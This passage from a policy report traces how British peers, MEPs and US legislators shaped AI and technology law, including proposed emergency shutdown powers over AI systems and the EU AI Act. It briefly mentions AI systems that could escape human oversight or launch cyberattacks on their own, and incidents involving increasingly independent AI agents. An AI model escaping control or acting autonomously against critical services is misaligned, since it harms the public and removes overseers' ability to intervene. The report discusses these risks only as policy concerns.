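| 4 June | The same demand as on 2 June | 221 to 116 |

By May the dispute had become a public campaign. More than 400 musicians, writers and other artists, including Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa, signed a letter supporting Kidron, and Elton John called ministers "absolute losers" on television.

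On 14 May MPs rejected the second version by 297 votes to 168, citing financial privilege because enforcing the regulations would cost public money. Kidron redrafted the amendment so that ministers would decide how to enforce it, which weakened the argument about cost. Five days later the Lords passed it with the largest vote of the dispute.

When MPs rejected that version too, Kidron reduced her demand again. Her amendment of 2 June required only a draft bill containing disclosure rules, rather than the rules themselves. MPs rejected it, and on 4 June peers insisted on it. If the Commons had then simply insisted on its refusal, double insistence would have killed the bill being amended.

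A deadlock over this bill would have been worse for ministers than one over most government bills. Because it had started in the Lords, the government could not have used the Parliament Acts to pass it and would have had to start again with a new bill. The government would also have lost years of work on data law, along with the deepfake offence that Baroness Owen had helped to put in the bill.

Support for Kidron's side fell from 287 votes on 19 May to 221 on 4 June, while the government's vote hardly changed. Some of the lost votes were probably just absences, but other peers may have felt that the elected House had made its decision.

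#### The settlement

Ministers offered more reporting but no duty on developers, and the Lords accepted on 11 June. The Act gives the government nine months, instead of 12, to publish both documents, and six months to make a statement on progress. The economic assessment must cover all four options in the consultation. According to Hogan Lovells, the report must also make proposals on five subjects:

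- technical ways for owners to control how developers use their work
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data
- disclosure of the works developers use and how they obtain them
- licensing
- enforcement, including by a regulator

The report must also consider systems developed abroad, which matters because many companies train their models outside Britain. In June 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim against the AI company Stability AI in the High Court because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. A disclosure rule would help copyright owners discover copying, but it would not by itself make foreign copying illegal in the UK.

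Hogan Lovells called the settlement "much watered down" and judged that the government had kept new duties on developers out of the bill. On the scale of concessions described earlier, peers had sought a duty to regulate and settled for a duty to report. On 6 June, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also announced a working group of MPs and peers. Some of the committee chairs he wanted to invite complained that it would duplicate evidence their committees had already taken.

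#### What the reports changed

The government published its progress statement in December 2025. The consultation had attracted more than 11,500 responses. Of the people who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case and only 3 per cent supported the government's opt-out. Respondents chose to take part, and many came from the creative industries, so the figures do not measure public opinion. Ministers could still see from them that the plan had little support among the people most affected.

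The economic assessment and the main report appeared on 18 March 2026, just within the legal deadline. The government said it no longer had a preferred option, having previously supported an opt-out exception. It did not propose an immediate law on disclosure, and planned to work with the industry on good practice. Copyright owners therefore kept the legal rights they had when Kidron began campaigning, but still had no general right to find out what a developer had copied.

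Kidron's campaign scores well on part of the attribution test. Ministers had opposed adding anything on copyright to the bill, but the Act requires the government to produce two documents and a progress statement by firm deadlines. The government offered concessions after it was defeated, and offered more as the defeats continued. Little besides the campaign explains the legal duty to report, which the government fulfilled on time.

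The decision to drop the opt-out is harder to credit to peers. It came nine months after the Act, under a new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and after a consultation that had gone badly for the policy. Artists, publishers and newspapers had campaigned against the opt-out throughout. The Lords probably helped by giving that campaign a series of votes to organise around and a date by which ministers had to state a position. By March 2026, Kidron's efforts on disclosure had produced a review but no change in the law.

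### Emergency powers over AI

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025. It updates rules that require providers of services such as energy, health care and drinking water to protect their computer systems, and extends those rules to data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a company would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning about it and send a fuller report within 72.

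Campaigners saw early that the bill could be used for AI. PauseAI UK had sent written evidence to the Commons bill committee by February 2026, according to the document list in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The most ambitious proposal came later from Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who would introduce the Artificial Superintelligence Bill that September.

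#### Sobel's new clause 12

Sobel tabled new clause 12 for the Commons report stage on 16 June. It would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". ControlAI published the text as Sobel's *kill switch amendment*.

The bill already gave ministers a general power to make security regulations. Sobel's clause dealt with the problem of scope by proposing an extra use for that power, which ministers would have been free to ignore. He requested much more in his later bill.

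The attempt to add a shutdown power still failed, and the bill went to the Lords the next day without one. The Commons figures were discouraging for anyone proposing a measure that ministers opposed. *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Vaz, 2026) records that MPs rejected new clause 13 by 255 votes to 77, though it would only have required the government to publish a strategy for reducing its dependence on foreign technology.

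#### What peers asked for

Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer, revived the shutdown power in the Lords. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), is far more detailed about when ministers could act. They would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- that something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network
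- that an AI system had caused or contributed to the problem
- that the result posed a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life

The power would cover data centres and any AI system available to large numbers of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Operators would have to install equipment that made a shutdown possible, keep a secure line to the government and practise for emergencies. Failing to do so could mean up to two years in prison. After ordering a shutdown, a minister would have seven days to explain the decision to Parliament, and the company could ask the High Court to overturn certain enforcement measures.

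Clement-Jones also wanted a report every six months on what had caused or might cause such emergencies. It would have to cover both cyberattacks by AI acting on its own and systems that could escape human oversight, including superintelligence.

Three of the clause's cross-references point to the wrong subsection, including the one for how a company applies to the court. These drafting mistakes are easy to correct, but if ministers had liked the idea, the mistakes would have given them another reason to offer their own text.

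Kidron proposed a five-word amendment to the same bill, adding "an AI product or service" to the existing rules, which cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. She wanted to find out whether the rules also covered chatbots and the large language models behind them. A minister could answer that question without accepting any new power.

#### Ministers reject a kill switch

The Grand Committee began considering these amendments on 1 September and met again on 3 September. A Lords Grand Committee does not hold votes, so peers can question a minister there but not defeat one.

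The government rejected the shutdown power. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or another country developed a similar one, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

This is a good argument against treating a national kill switch as protection from superintelligence, but it is less convincing against the narrower case in Clement-Jones's clause. If an AI system in a British data centre were disrupting hospitals, switching it off could help even if copies were running in California. It would help less if the attack came from abroad. Kelly (2026) reported a different objection in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that Britain also needs to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. In June, MPs had rejected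 a strategy for doing that.

On 4 September, the day after the committee's second meeting, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were nevertheless exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

### The government's own AI clause

On 12 October Narayan told MPs that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI cyberattacks and loss of control. He mentioned risks that spread from one organisation to another, near-miss reporting and better investigation of AI incidents. He also promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the companies that would have to carry them out.

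The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's stated purpose was to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring, and consultation and regulations were to follow.

The clause applies to AI companies through their customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" and come under the bill. This could include a foreign developer, and even one whose model the customer had downloaded and adapted. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or order it to run tests, and penalise it for refusing.

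| | Clement-Jones's clause | Government's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Stop an AI system during an emergency | Learn how AI incidents happen and prevent more |
| Companies covered | Data centres and providers of widely used AI | AI developers that supply regulated services, including foreign ones |
| Main powers | Order a shutdown; require equipment and practice for one | Inspect companies; test systems; make developers run tests |
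| Penalty for disobeying | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both | Sanctions |
| Left to regulations | The shutdown power and operators' duties | Much of the detail, after consultation |

The government's version would be useful earlier, because inspectors could look for a fault before it caused a disaster. But it does not give ministers the emergency power that Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted, or simply add chatbots to the list of regulated digital services, as Kidron's wording would have done.

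#### The bill returns to the Commons

Peers defeated the government twice on the bill in October, though neither defeat was over AI. They voted for regular reviews of whether the law was working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

On 16 November the Lords National Resilience Committee, a select committee examining how well the country could cope with a crisis, called Britain "underprepared" for potentially catastrophic risks. It said the bill would set a useful minimum standard but was too limited. The committee wanted ministers to regulate more organisations and give regulators enough staff and money to enforce the rules. The Cabinet Office promised only to review the report carefully.

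The committee timed its report well, publishing it eight days before MPs considered the Lords' changes to the bill. But on 24 November MPs rejected Lords amendment 108 by 260 votes to 98. Labour MPs cast 258 of the 260 votes for rejection, and no Liberal Democrat voted, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The amendment was probably one of the two that peers had passed against the government's wishes, because ministers would have had no reason to oppose one of their own. Business Quarter reported that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

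### Did peers get AI into the bill?

The order of events suggests that the campaigners had some influence. Sobel raised AI emergencies in June, peers followed in the summer, and ministers proposed an AI clause in October. The clause also overlaps with what peers wanted, since Clement-Jones had asked for regular reports on the causes of AI emergencies and the government said it wanted to understand how AI incidents happen. Narayan's promise to consider proposals with parliamentarians shows that ministers expected to have to discuss the subject with them.

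But ministers did not adopt the campaigners' main demand, and they had several other reasons to act. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, Narayan cited the growing independence of these systems as a reason for the October measures. He did not mention any member's amendment.

Ministers also had to negotiate for access to new models. The AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Narayan said the government had spent the previous few weeks talking to AI developers and the United States to "retain access" before release. Some of the talks took place at a meeting the King hosted in Scotland. Having to negotiate for this access gives the government an obvious reason to want a legal power to test.

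Cyberattacks had become a bigger political issue too. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Nine days after tabling the AI clause, the government promised in its budget to consult on who should be liable for breaches caused by insecure technology (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). An Anthropic researcher's public resignation in September had added to the alarm about AI itself. The change of prime minister in July also makes the government's earlier position a less reliable guide to what it would have done anyway.

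Two events came too late to have prompted the government's clause, though either could have made MPs more willing to accept it. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency security fixes on 21 October, two days after the government tabled the clause. The National Resilience Committee reported four weeks after the clause was tabled.

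The incidents and the government's need for access therefore explain the clause better than pressure from peers. Sobel and Clement-Jones made it harder for ministers to finish the bill without discussing AI, and may have affected when ministers acted. For now, the clause fails the last part of the test because nobody can use the new powers until the bill becomes law and ministers make the regulations.

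### Wide powers, added late

Members had asked the government to bring AI into the bill, but it did so late, which gave them little chance to examine the change. Smith complained that ministers had "quietly" tabled a clause with very broad powers at the last main stage for amendments. She expected the following Monday to be the only real opportunity to scrutinise it.

MPs had another chance to examine the clause on 24 November, but by then they were considering the Lords' changes as a group and could not call witnesses or go through it in a bill committee. The Commons committee had finished in February. The Lords committee that checks whether bills give ministers too much power had reported on the bill on 21 July, three months before the government tabled the AI clause.

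Smith also feared that companies would delay or withhold new models in Britain. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The difference suggests that regulation can affect access, but the British figure predates the new powers, so it cannot show how much an inspection or a test would further reduce access.

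Ministers can reply that the incidents were recent, the bill was already before Parliament and a separate AI bill might have taken another year. They have also promised to consult before making regulations, which will let companies and campaigners comment on what inspectors may demand and which developers count as critical suppliers. MPs and peers will have less influence then, so they need to put any limits they want on the new powers into the bill before the two Houses agree on a final text.

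## Amending and vetoing laws in the European Parliament

MEPs had an entire AI law to amend, whereas British MPs and peers had to fit their AI proposals into bills that ministers had written for other purposes. The AI Act could not pass without Parliament's agreement, so Parliament was able to change large parts of it between 2021 and 2024. But a small team negotiated the final deal on Parliament's behalf, and most MEPs had little say in it.

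### How a committee writes Parliament's position

Parliament's president sends each Commission proposal to one committee, or to two or three working jointly. Another committee or a political group has two weeks to challenge the choice, and the group leaders then settle the dispute, as Mańko (2024) explains in *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*. These disputes matter because a committee on civil liberties and a committee on industry would probably write very different laws. The dispute over the AI Act lasted from spring to December 2021 and ended with the internal market and civil liberties committees sharing the proposal.

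The political groups then compete to name the rapporteur. Each group gets points in proportion to its size, and its coordinator on the committee uses them to bid for reports. The winning group names the rapporteur, and every other group can appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate on its behalf. An MEP who wants either job has to convince their group's coordinator first. Committees that share a proposal each appoint a rapporteur. For the AI Act these were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

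Once the rapporteur has published a draft report, any MEP, on the committee or not, can table amendments. MEPs tabled more than 3,000 to the AI Act. The rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs merge rival amendments into compromise amendments. An ordinary amendment can normally change only one article or paragraph, but a compromise can cover several at once, according to TermCoord's *Terminology for Parliamentary Work* (2024). If the committee adopts a compromise, the amendments it replaces are dropped without a vote. The most reliable way to get an idea into the report is therefore to persuade the rapporteur or a shadow to put it in a compromise.

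The main committee stages usually come about a month apart to leave time for translation, according to AALEP's *A Guide to the Work of EP Committees*. The AI Act took much longer. Benifei and Tudorache published their draft in April 2022, and the two committees adopted the final version in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7.

If another committee has permission to give an opinion, its members get a second chance to pass amendments that the lead committee rejected. Mańko notes that their committee can take those amendments directly to the plenary, the full Parliament.

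### From the plenary to the trilogue

A committee can decide by a majority of its members to open negotiations on the basis of its report. One-tenth of MEPs, currently 72, have until the end of the day after the decision is announced to demand a plenary vote on it. If the plenary refuses, the report returns at the next session and members can propose amendments (European Parliament, 2023). Major laws often get a full plenary vote anyway. A plenary amendment needs the backing of a committee, a political group or one-twentieth of MEPs, currently 36.

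In the trilogue, the committee's chair or a vice-chair presides over the rapporteur's team, and the shadow rapporteurs can attend. The country that holds the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for the national governments. The negotiators work from a four-column document showing the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the compromise so far. Laloux and Delreux found that trilogues add little new wording, but choosing between three existing versions can still decide the policy.

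Once Parliament and Council negotiators reach a deal, the plenary almost always has to accept or reject it as a whole. According to the European Parliament, the two institutions agreed every law under the ordinary procedure between 2019 and 2024 at first reading or early in the second, so none went to conciliation, the formal last stage for resolving disagreements.

| Stage | What an MEP without a special role can do | Who has more control |
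|---|---|---|
| Choice of committee | Ask their group or committee to challenge it | Group leaders |
| Committee | Table amendments, and vote if they are a member | Rapporteur and shadows |
| Plenary, before talks | Find 35 colleagues to propose an amendment, or 71 to force a vote on opening talks | The larger groups |
| Trilogue | Brief their group's shadow rapporteur | The negotiators |
| Plenary, after a deal | Vote for or against the whole text | The groups that made the deal |

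An ordinary MEP has the most influence in committee, before the compromises are final, and the least in the trilogue, where Parliament's negotiators may give up an amendment to save something they want more.

### What Parliament changed in the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal that December after a three-day trilogue, and Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

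| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | No specific rules | Duties for every developer of a foundation model, including reducing risks | Basic duties for most developers; risk duties only for the most powerful models |
| Live biometric identification in public | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with narrower exceptions and more safeguards |
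| Emotion recognition | Allowed, with a duty to tell people | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |

#### General-purpose models

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as choosing job applicants. It did not deal specifically with a model that could do thousands of different tasks.

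National governments noticed this gap early. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed a position that would have applied some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details later. Parliament's negotiators settled their approach in spring 2023, when ChatGPT had made the subject hard to avoid, and wrote the duties into the law itself. Developers of foundation models, which other companies can adapt for many purposes, would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them. Developers of models that generate content would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

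In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

The final law has two tiers. Most developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in the second tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

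Parliament therefore won legal duties that three of the largest member states had tried to replace with voluntary codes. In return, it gave up risk duties for smaller models. Parliament can't take full credit for the chapter, because the Council had raised the subject first and ChatGPT would probably have led to some kind of rule anyway. But Parliament's resistance in the final month best explains why the rule was binding.

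#### Live biometric identification

Real-time remote biometric identification means comparing people's faces or other features with a database as they pass a camera. The Commission wanted to ban police from doing this in public places, except to find victims, prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate people suspected of serious crimes.

Parliament removed all the exceptions and extended the ban to companies and other public bodies. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, tried to restore some exceptions in the June 2023 plenary and lost. Parliament gave up the complete ban in the trilogue because governments in the Council insisted their police needed the technology.

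Parliament lost the principle but got stricter conditions, which make the exceptions harder to use than they would have been under the Commission's 2021 text. The Commission's exception for suspects covered 32 kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, while the final one covers 16 with a maximum of at least four. Police must also assess the effect on people's rights and register the system, though in an emergency they can register it later. A court or independent authority must approve each use, as the Commission had already proposed.

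#### Emotion recognition

Some companies sell software meant to infer emotions from a person's face or voice. The Commission proposed that people should be told when such software was analysing them, and classed its use by police and border authorities as high-risk. Parliament wanted to ban it in four settings and secured bans in two, workplaces and education.

Parliament lost the bans on emotion recognition in policing and border control, which governments run. The Council could accept limits on employers and schools far more easily than limits on its members' own security services. Negotiators did classify the remaining uses of emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight. The ban in workplaces and schools took effect in February 2025, but the high-risk duties don't apply yet because the EU has postponed them.

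### The contest over simplifying the Act

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to have technical standards explaining how to comply, but the two European bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, a law to delay and simplify parts of the Act.

Parliament again gave the proposal to the internal market and civil liberties committees. The co-rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. On 26 March 2026 MEPs adopted their position by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

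| | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Start once standards are ready, by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Start on those final dates | As Parliament proposed |
| Hidden labels on content from existing AI systems | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| "Nudifier" systems | No ban | Ban | Ban, from 2 December 2026 |
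| Products with their own safety laws | Stay under the AI Act | Lighter duties for many products | Only machinery moves out |

Parliament gave companies certainty about timing but gave up the chance of the high-risk rules starting sooner. It was slightly stricter than the Commission on labelling, and the final date was a compromise.

#### The ban on nudifiers

The clearest addition was a ban on AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed one, and The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* says Parliament treated the ban as non-negotiable in the talks. The final ban also covers images of child sexual abuse.

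The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also prohibits a company from selling any system, including a general-purpose image generator, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken adequate precautions. It bans people from using any AI system to make them, but does not cover cartoons or images made with the subject's consent.

In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, McNamara said he was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban". Parliament has a good claim to the ban, since it was added after the law was proposed. But the scandal over Grok's sexualised images had given governments the same reason to act, so they might have accepted a ban without much pressure, although MEPs had a suitable law open for amendment at the right moment.

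#### Which products stay under the Act

Parliament wanted less regulation of AI in products than the Council did. Kokalari said it wanted to move the AI rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices out of the AI Act and into the 12 laws that cover such products. The Council agreed to this only for machinery, a change Germany had demanded, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

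A deal had been expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but this disagreement delayed it. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Both sides were short of time, because without a new law the high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August even though the standards were not ready. The deadline gave Parliament leverage to demand additions such as the nudifier ban, but it would have had more leverage if most MEPs had been willing to let the original date stand.

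#### The final vote

On 16 June the plenary approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The right-wing Patriots for Europe group moved to reject it and lost by 468 to 135. The conservative ECR group had tabled amendments, but the plenary did not vote on them because a majority backed the negotiated text, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ECR thought the changes did too little for business. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act, though they welcomed the nudifier ban.

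The Council gave its approval on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine those developers |
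| 2 December 2026 | The nudifier ban, and hidden labels for older systems that generate content |
| 2 August 2027 | Each country must have a scheme for testing AI under a regulator's supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as toys and medical devices |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. She thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding, so in her view a delay doesn't solve the problem. The standards bodies had also published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service keeps up to date. If the rest are late again, companies will have the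 same argument for another delay in 2027.

### MEPs and the code of practice

MEPs find it harder to keep their influence over a law after it passes. They had no vote on the code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners.

The third draft of the code, in March 2025, made it optional for companies to assess several risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as large-scale discrimination. Benifei and other MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that making these assessments voluntary was "dangerous, undemocratic". They argued that a code could not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed.

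The final code, published on 10 July 2025, moved closer to them. Companies that sign it must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they decide which serious risks their model might pose. But they must assess only four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company can still consider discrimination and conclude that its model does not create a serious enough risk.

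The change came after the MEPs' letter and moved in the direction they wanted, so the letter probably had some effect. But civil society groups taking part in the drafting had made the same complaint, and the experts had promised to revise the text anyway. The letter carried more weight than most because its signatories could say what the negotiators had meant, though they could not force the Commission to agree.

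OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other leading developers signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can propose its own way to comply.

### Two vetoes

Parliament can also reject a law completely. It rejected a directive on software patents in 2005 and an international treaty on counterfeiting in 2012, and neither has been revived.

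#### Software patents, 2005

In 2002 the Commission proposed common rules on patents for inventions that use software. Large companies such as Nokia and Siemens wanted the rules, but small firms and open-source programmers feared having to pay for, or avoid, basic programming techniques that someone else had patented.

Parliament voted in September 2003 to limit software patents sharply. The Council removed most of the limits. Parliament asked the Commission to start again, but the Commission refused, and the Council adopted its own version in March 2005. That took the directive to a second reading, where Parliament needs a majority of all its members to amend or reject the Council's text. The rapporteur, former French prime minister Michel Rocard, proposed restoring the limits.

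On 6 July 2005 MEPs rejected the directive by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions. The margin was so large because both sides voted to reject it, for opposite reasons. Opponents of software patents wanted to stop the Council's version, while supporters feared that Rocard's amendments might pass and preferred no directive to a restrictive one.

The Commission did not make a new proposal, but rejecting the directive did not abolish software patents. The European Patent Office, which is not an EU body, kept granting them for inventions it considered technical, and national courts kept applying their own countries' law. Campaigners had stopped the EU from writing that practice into law, but a veto could not change the practice itself.

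#### ACTA, 2012

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty among the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries on enforcing copyright, trademarks and similar rights. Governments negotiated it largely in secret. Critics feared that it would encourage internet companies to monitor their users for copyright infringement.

The EU and 22 of its member states signed the treaty in January 2012. Kader Arif, Parliament's rapporteur, resigned in protest at how governments had handled it, and tens of thousands of people demonstrated across Europe the next month. Poland and several other countries suspended ratification. The Commission asked the EU's Court of Justice to check whether the treaty was lawful, which could have delayed a vote until the protests had died down, but Parliament decided not to wait for the court.

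Under the Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, the EU needs Parliament's consent to join most international agreements, but MEPs cannot amend them. David Martin, the British Labour MEP who replaced Kader Arif as rapporteur on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), recommended rejecting it. Parliament did so on 4 July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. It was the first time Parliament had used this power to reject a trade agreement.

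The Commission withdrew its question to the court that December. The vote ended the EU's part in ACTA and helped stop the treaty from taking effect elsewhere, since it needed six ratifications and only Japan ratified it. The protests deserve much of the credit, because governments had begun to back away months before MEPs voted.

The dispute continued over other laws. In 2019 Parliament voted 348 to 274 to approve a copyright directive that made large platforms responsible for some of what their users upload. Many of ACTA's critics opposed that too. A veto blocks one proposal, but the Commission can return with a different one when Parliament's membership or public opinion has changed.

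### Objecting to the Commission's later rules

EU laws often let the Commission fill in or update details through delegated acts. Under the AI Act, it can use them to add uses to the high-risk list or change the computing threshold for the most powerful models.

Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act within three months, and either can extend the deadline by another three. At any time, either can revoke the Commission's power to make such acts, but acts already in force remain valid. Parliament cannot amend a delegated act, and to veto one it needs a majority of all its members, currently 361, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against the veto.

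Blocking a delegated act requires the votes of a majority of all MEPs, which is difficult to reach. In July 2022 MEPs tried to stop an act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments, but got 278 of the 353 votes they needed. An objection can succeed when the political groups agree. In September 2016 Parliament rejected rules on information sheets for small investors by 602 votes to 4. The Commission rewrote the rules, and the EU postponed the underlying law by a year.

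The Council sometimes blocks a delegated act that Parliament has let through. In April 2019 MEPs declined to block an act that favoured Wi-Fi over mobile networks for communication between cars, but national governments blocked it in the Council three months later. An MEP who expects to lose a vote to block an act may therefore do better by lobbying ministers.

Parliament has much less power over implementing acts, which the Commission uses to apply a law uniformly. Under rules published by the European Parliament (2025), MEPs can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers and ask the Commission to withdraw or change it, but the Commission can usually refuse. The AI Act lets the Commission use an implementing act to make a code of practice valid throughout the EU, so MEPs could not veto that decision.

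Negotiators choose between delegated and implementing acts while they are writing the law. In the omnibus, the Council kept most product laws under the AI Act, but the Commission can lift AI Act duties that those laws already cover to the same standard. It must do so by delegated act, and the first decisions are due by August 2027. If MEPs think the Commission has exempted too much, they will have at least three months to veto the act, which takes 361 votes.

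## Spending limits, defence bills and holds in the US Congress

A single US senator can delay a bill for weeks, whereas an MEP needs 360 colleagues to veto one of the Commission's delegated acts. Congress can also stop an agency's work by refusing to pay for it. Members have four main ways to use these powers.

| Instrument | Who can start it | What it takes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
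| Rider on a spending bill | Any member, but mostly those on the appropriations committees | A place in a law that funds the government | Usually one fiscal year |
| Amendment to the defence bill | Any member, if leaders allow it | A place in the text that negotiators agree in private | Permanent, unless the text sets an end date |
| Hold | Any senator | A willingness to object | Until the senator lifts it or the majority spends the time to overcome it |
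| Resolution cancelling an agency rule | Any member | A simple majority in each chamber | Permanent |

All but the hold end in a law, so the president can veto them.

### Riders that forbid spending

Congress is supposed to pass 12 spending bills before each fiscal year begins on 1 October. A subcommittee drafts each bill, the full appropriations committee amends it, and then the whole chamber votes. A rider forbids agencies to spend the bill's money on a particular activity, and usually begins "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to". Officials who spend the money anyway break a law that carries criminal penalties, so agencies normally obey.

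Members of the subcommittee have the best chance of adding a rider, because they can put it in the first draft. Other members have to propose it on the floor, which is harder in the House. A House amendment must be relevant to the text it changes and usually needs the Rules Committee's approval in advance. House rules also bar new policy in a spending bill, though they allow a simple limit on the use of its money. Senate rules similarly restrict spending bills, but senators can propose amendments on any subject to most other bills. Senate leaders often try to limit the number of votes, but a senator who is refused one can retaliate by slowing the bill down.

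A rider controls only the money in its own bill. It can stop an agency from acting but cannot make the agency do anything well. Congress can also end a programme by removing its funding, as it did with the American supersonic airliner.

#### The supersonic airliner

In the 1960s the federal government paid Boeing to develop a rival to Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, attacked the project for years as a waste of money, and environmental groups objected to its noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere.

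In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove the project's $290 million, but House negotiators got most of it back. Proxmire then filibustered the transport spending bill, prolonging debate to prevent a vote, until leaders agreed to fund the aircraft only until the end of March and to hold a separate vote on it.

On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46 six days later. A new House rule probably helped Proxmire's side by recording members' names in votes that had previously been anonymous. In May the House narrowly voted to revive the project, but the Senate refused.

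President Nixon wanted the aircraft and Boeing was still building the prototypes, so Congress clearly changed the executive's policy. Rising costs might have ended the project later anyway.

#### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Total Information Awareness. Its researchers wanted to search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and bank transactions, for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Press reports that November caused a public outcry.

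Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed an amendment to a large spending bill to restrict the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme, and the Senate accepted it on 23 January 2003 without a recorded vote. Under the resulting law, the programme would lose its funding after 90 days unless Congress received a detailed report. The law also barred agencies from using the system on Americans without Congress's permission. The Pentagon delivered the report in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness.

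That September Congress stopped the programme's funding in the defence spending bill for 2004. The bill passed the House by 407 to 15 and the Senate by 95 to 0, though those votes covered the whole defence budget, not just surveillance.

Congress closed the DARPA office and ended the programme in its original form, but the law allowed some of the software to continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 *National Journal* reported that parts of the programme had survived under new names at a research office based at the National Security Agency.

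#### Heritable embryo editing

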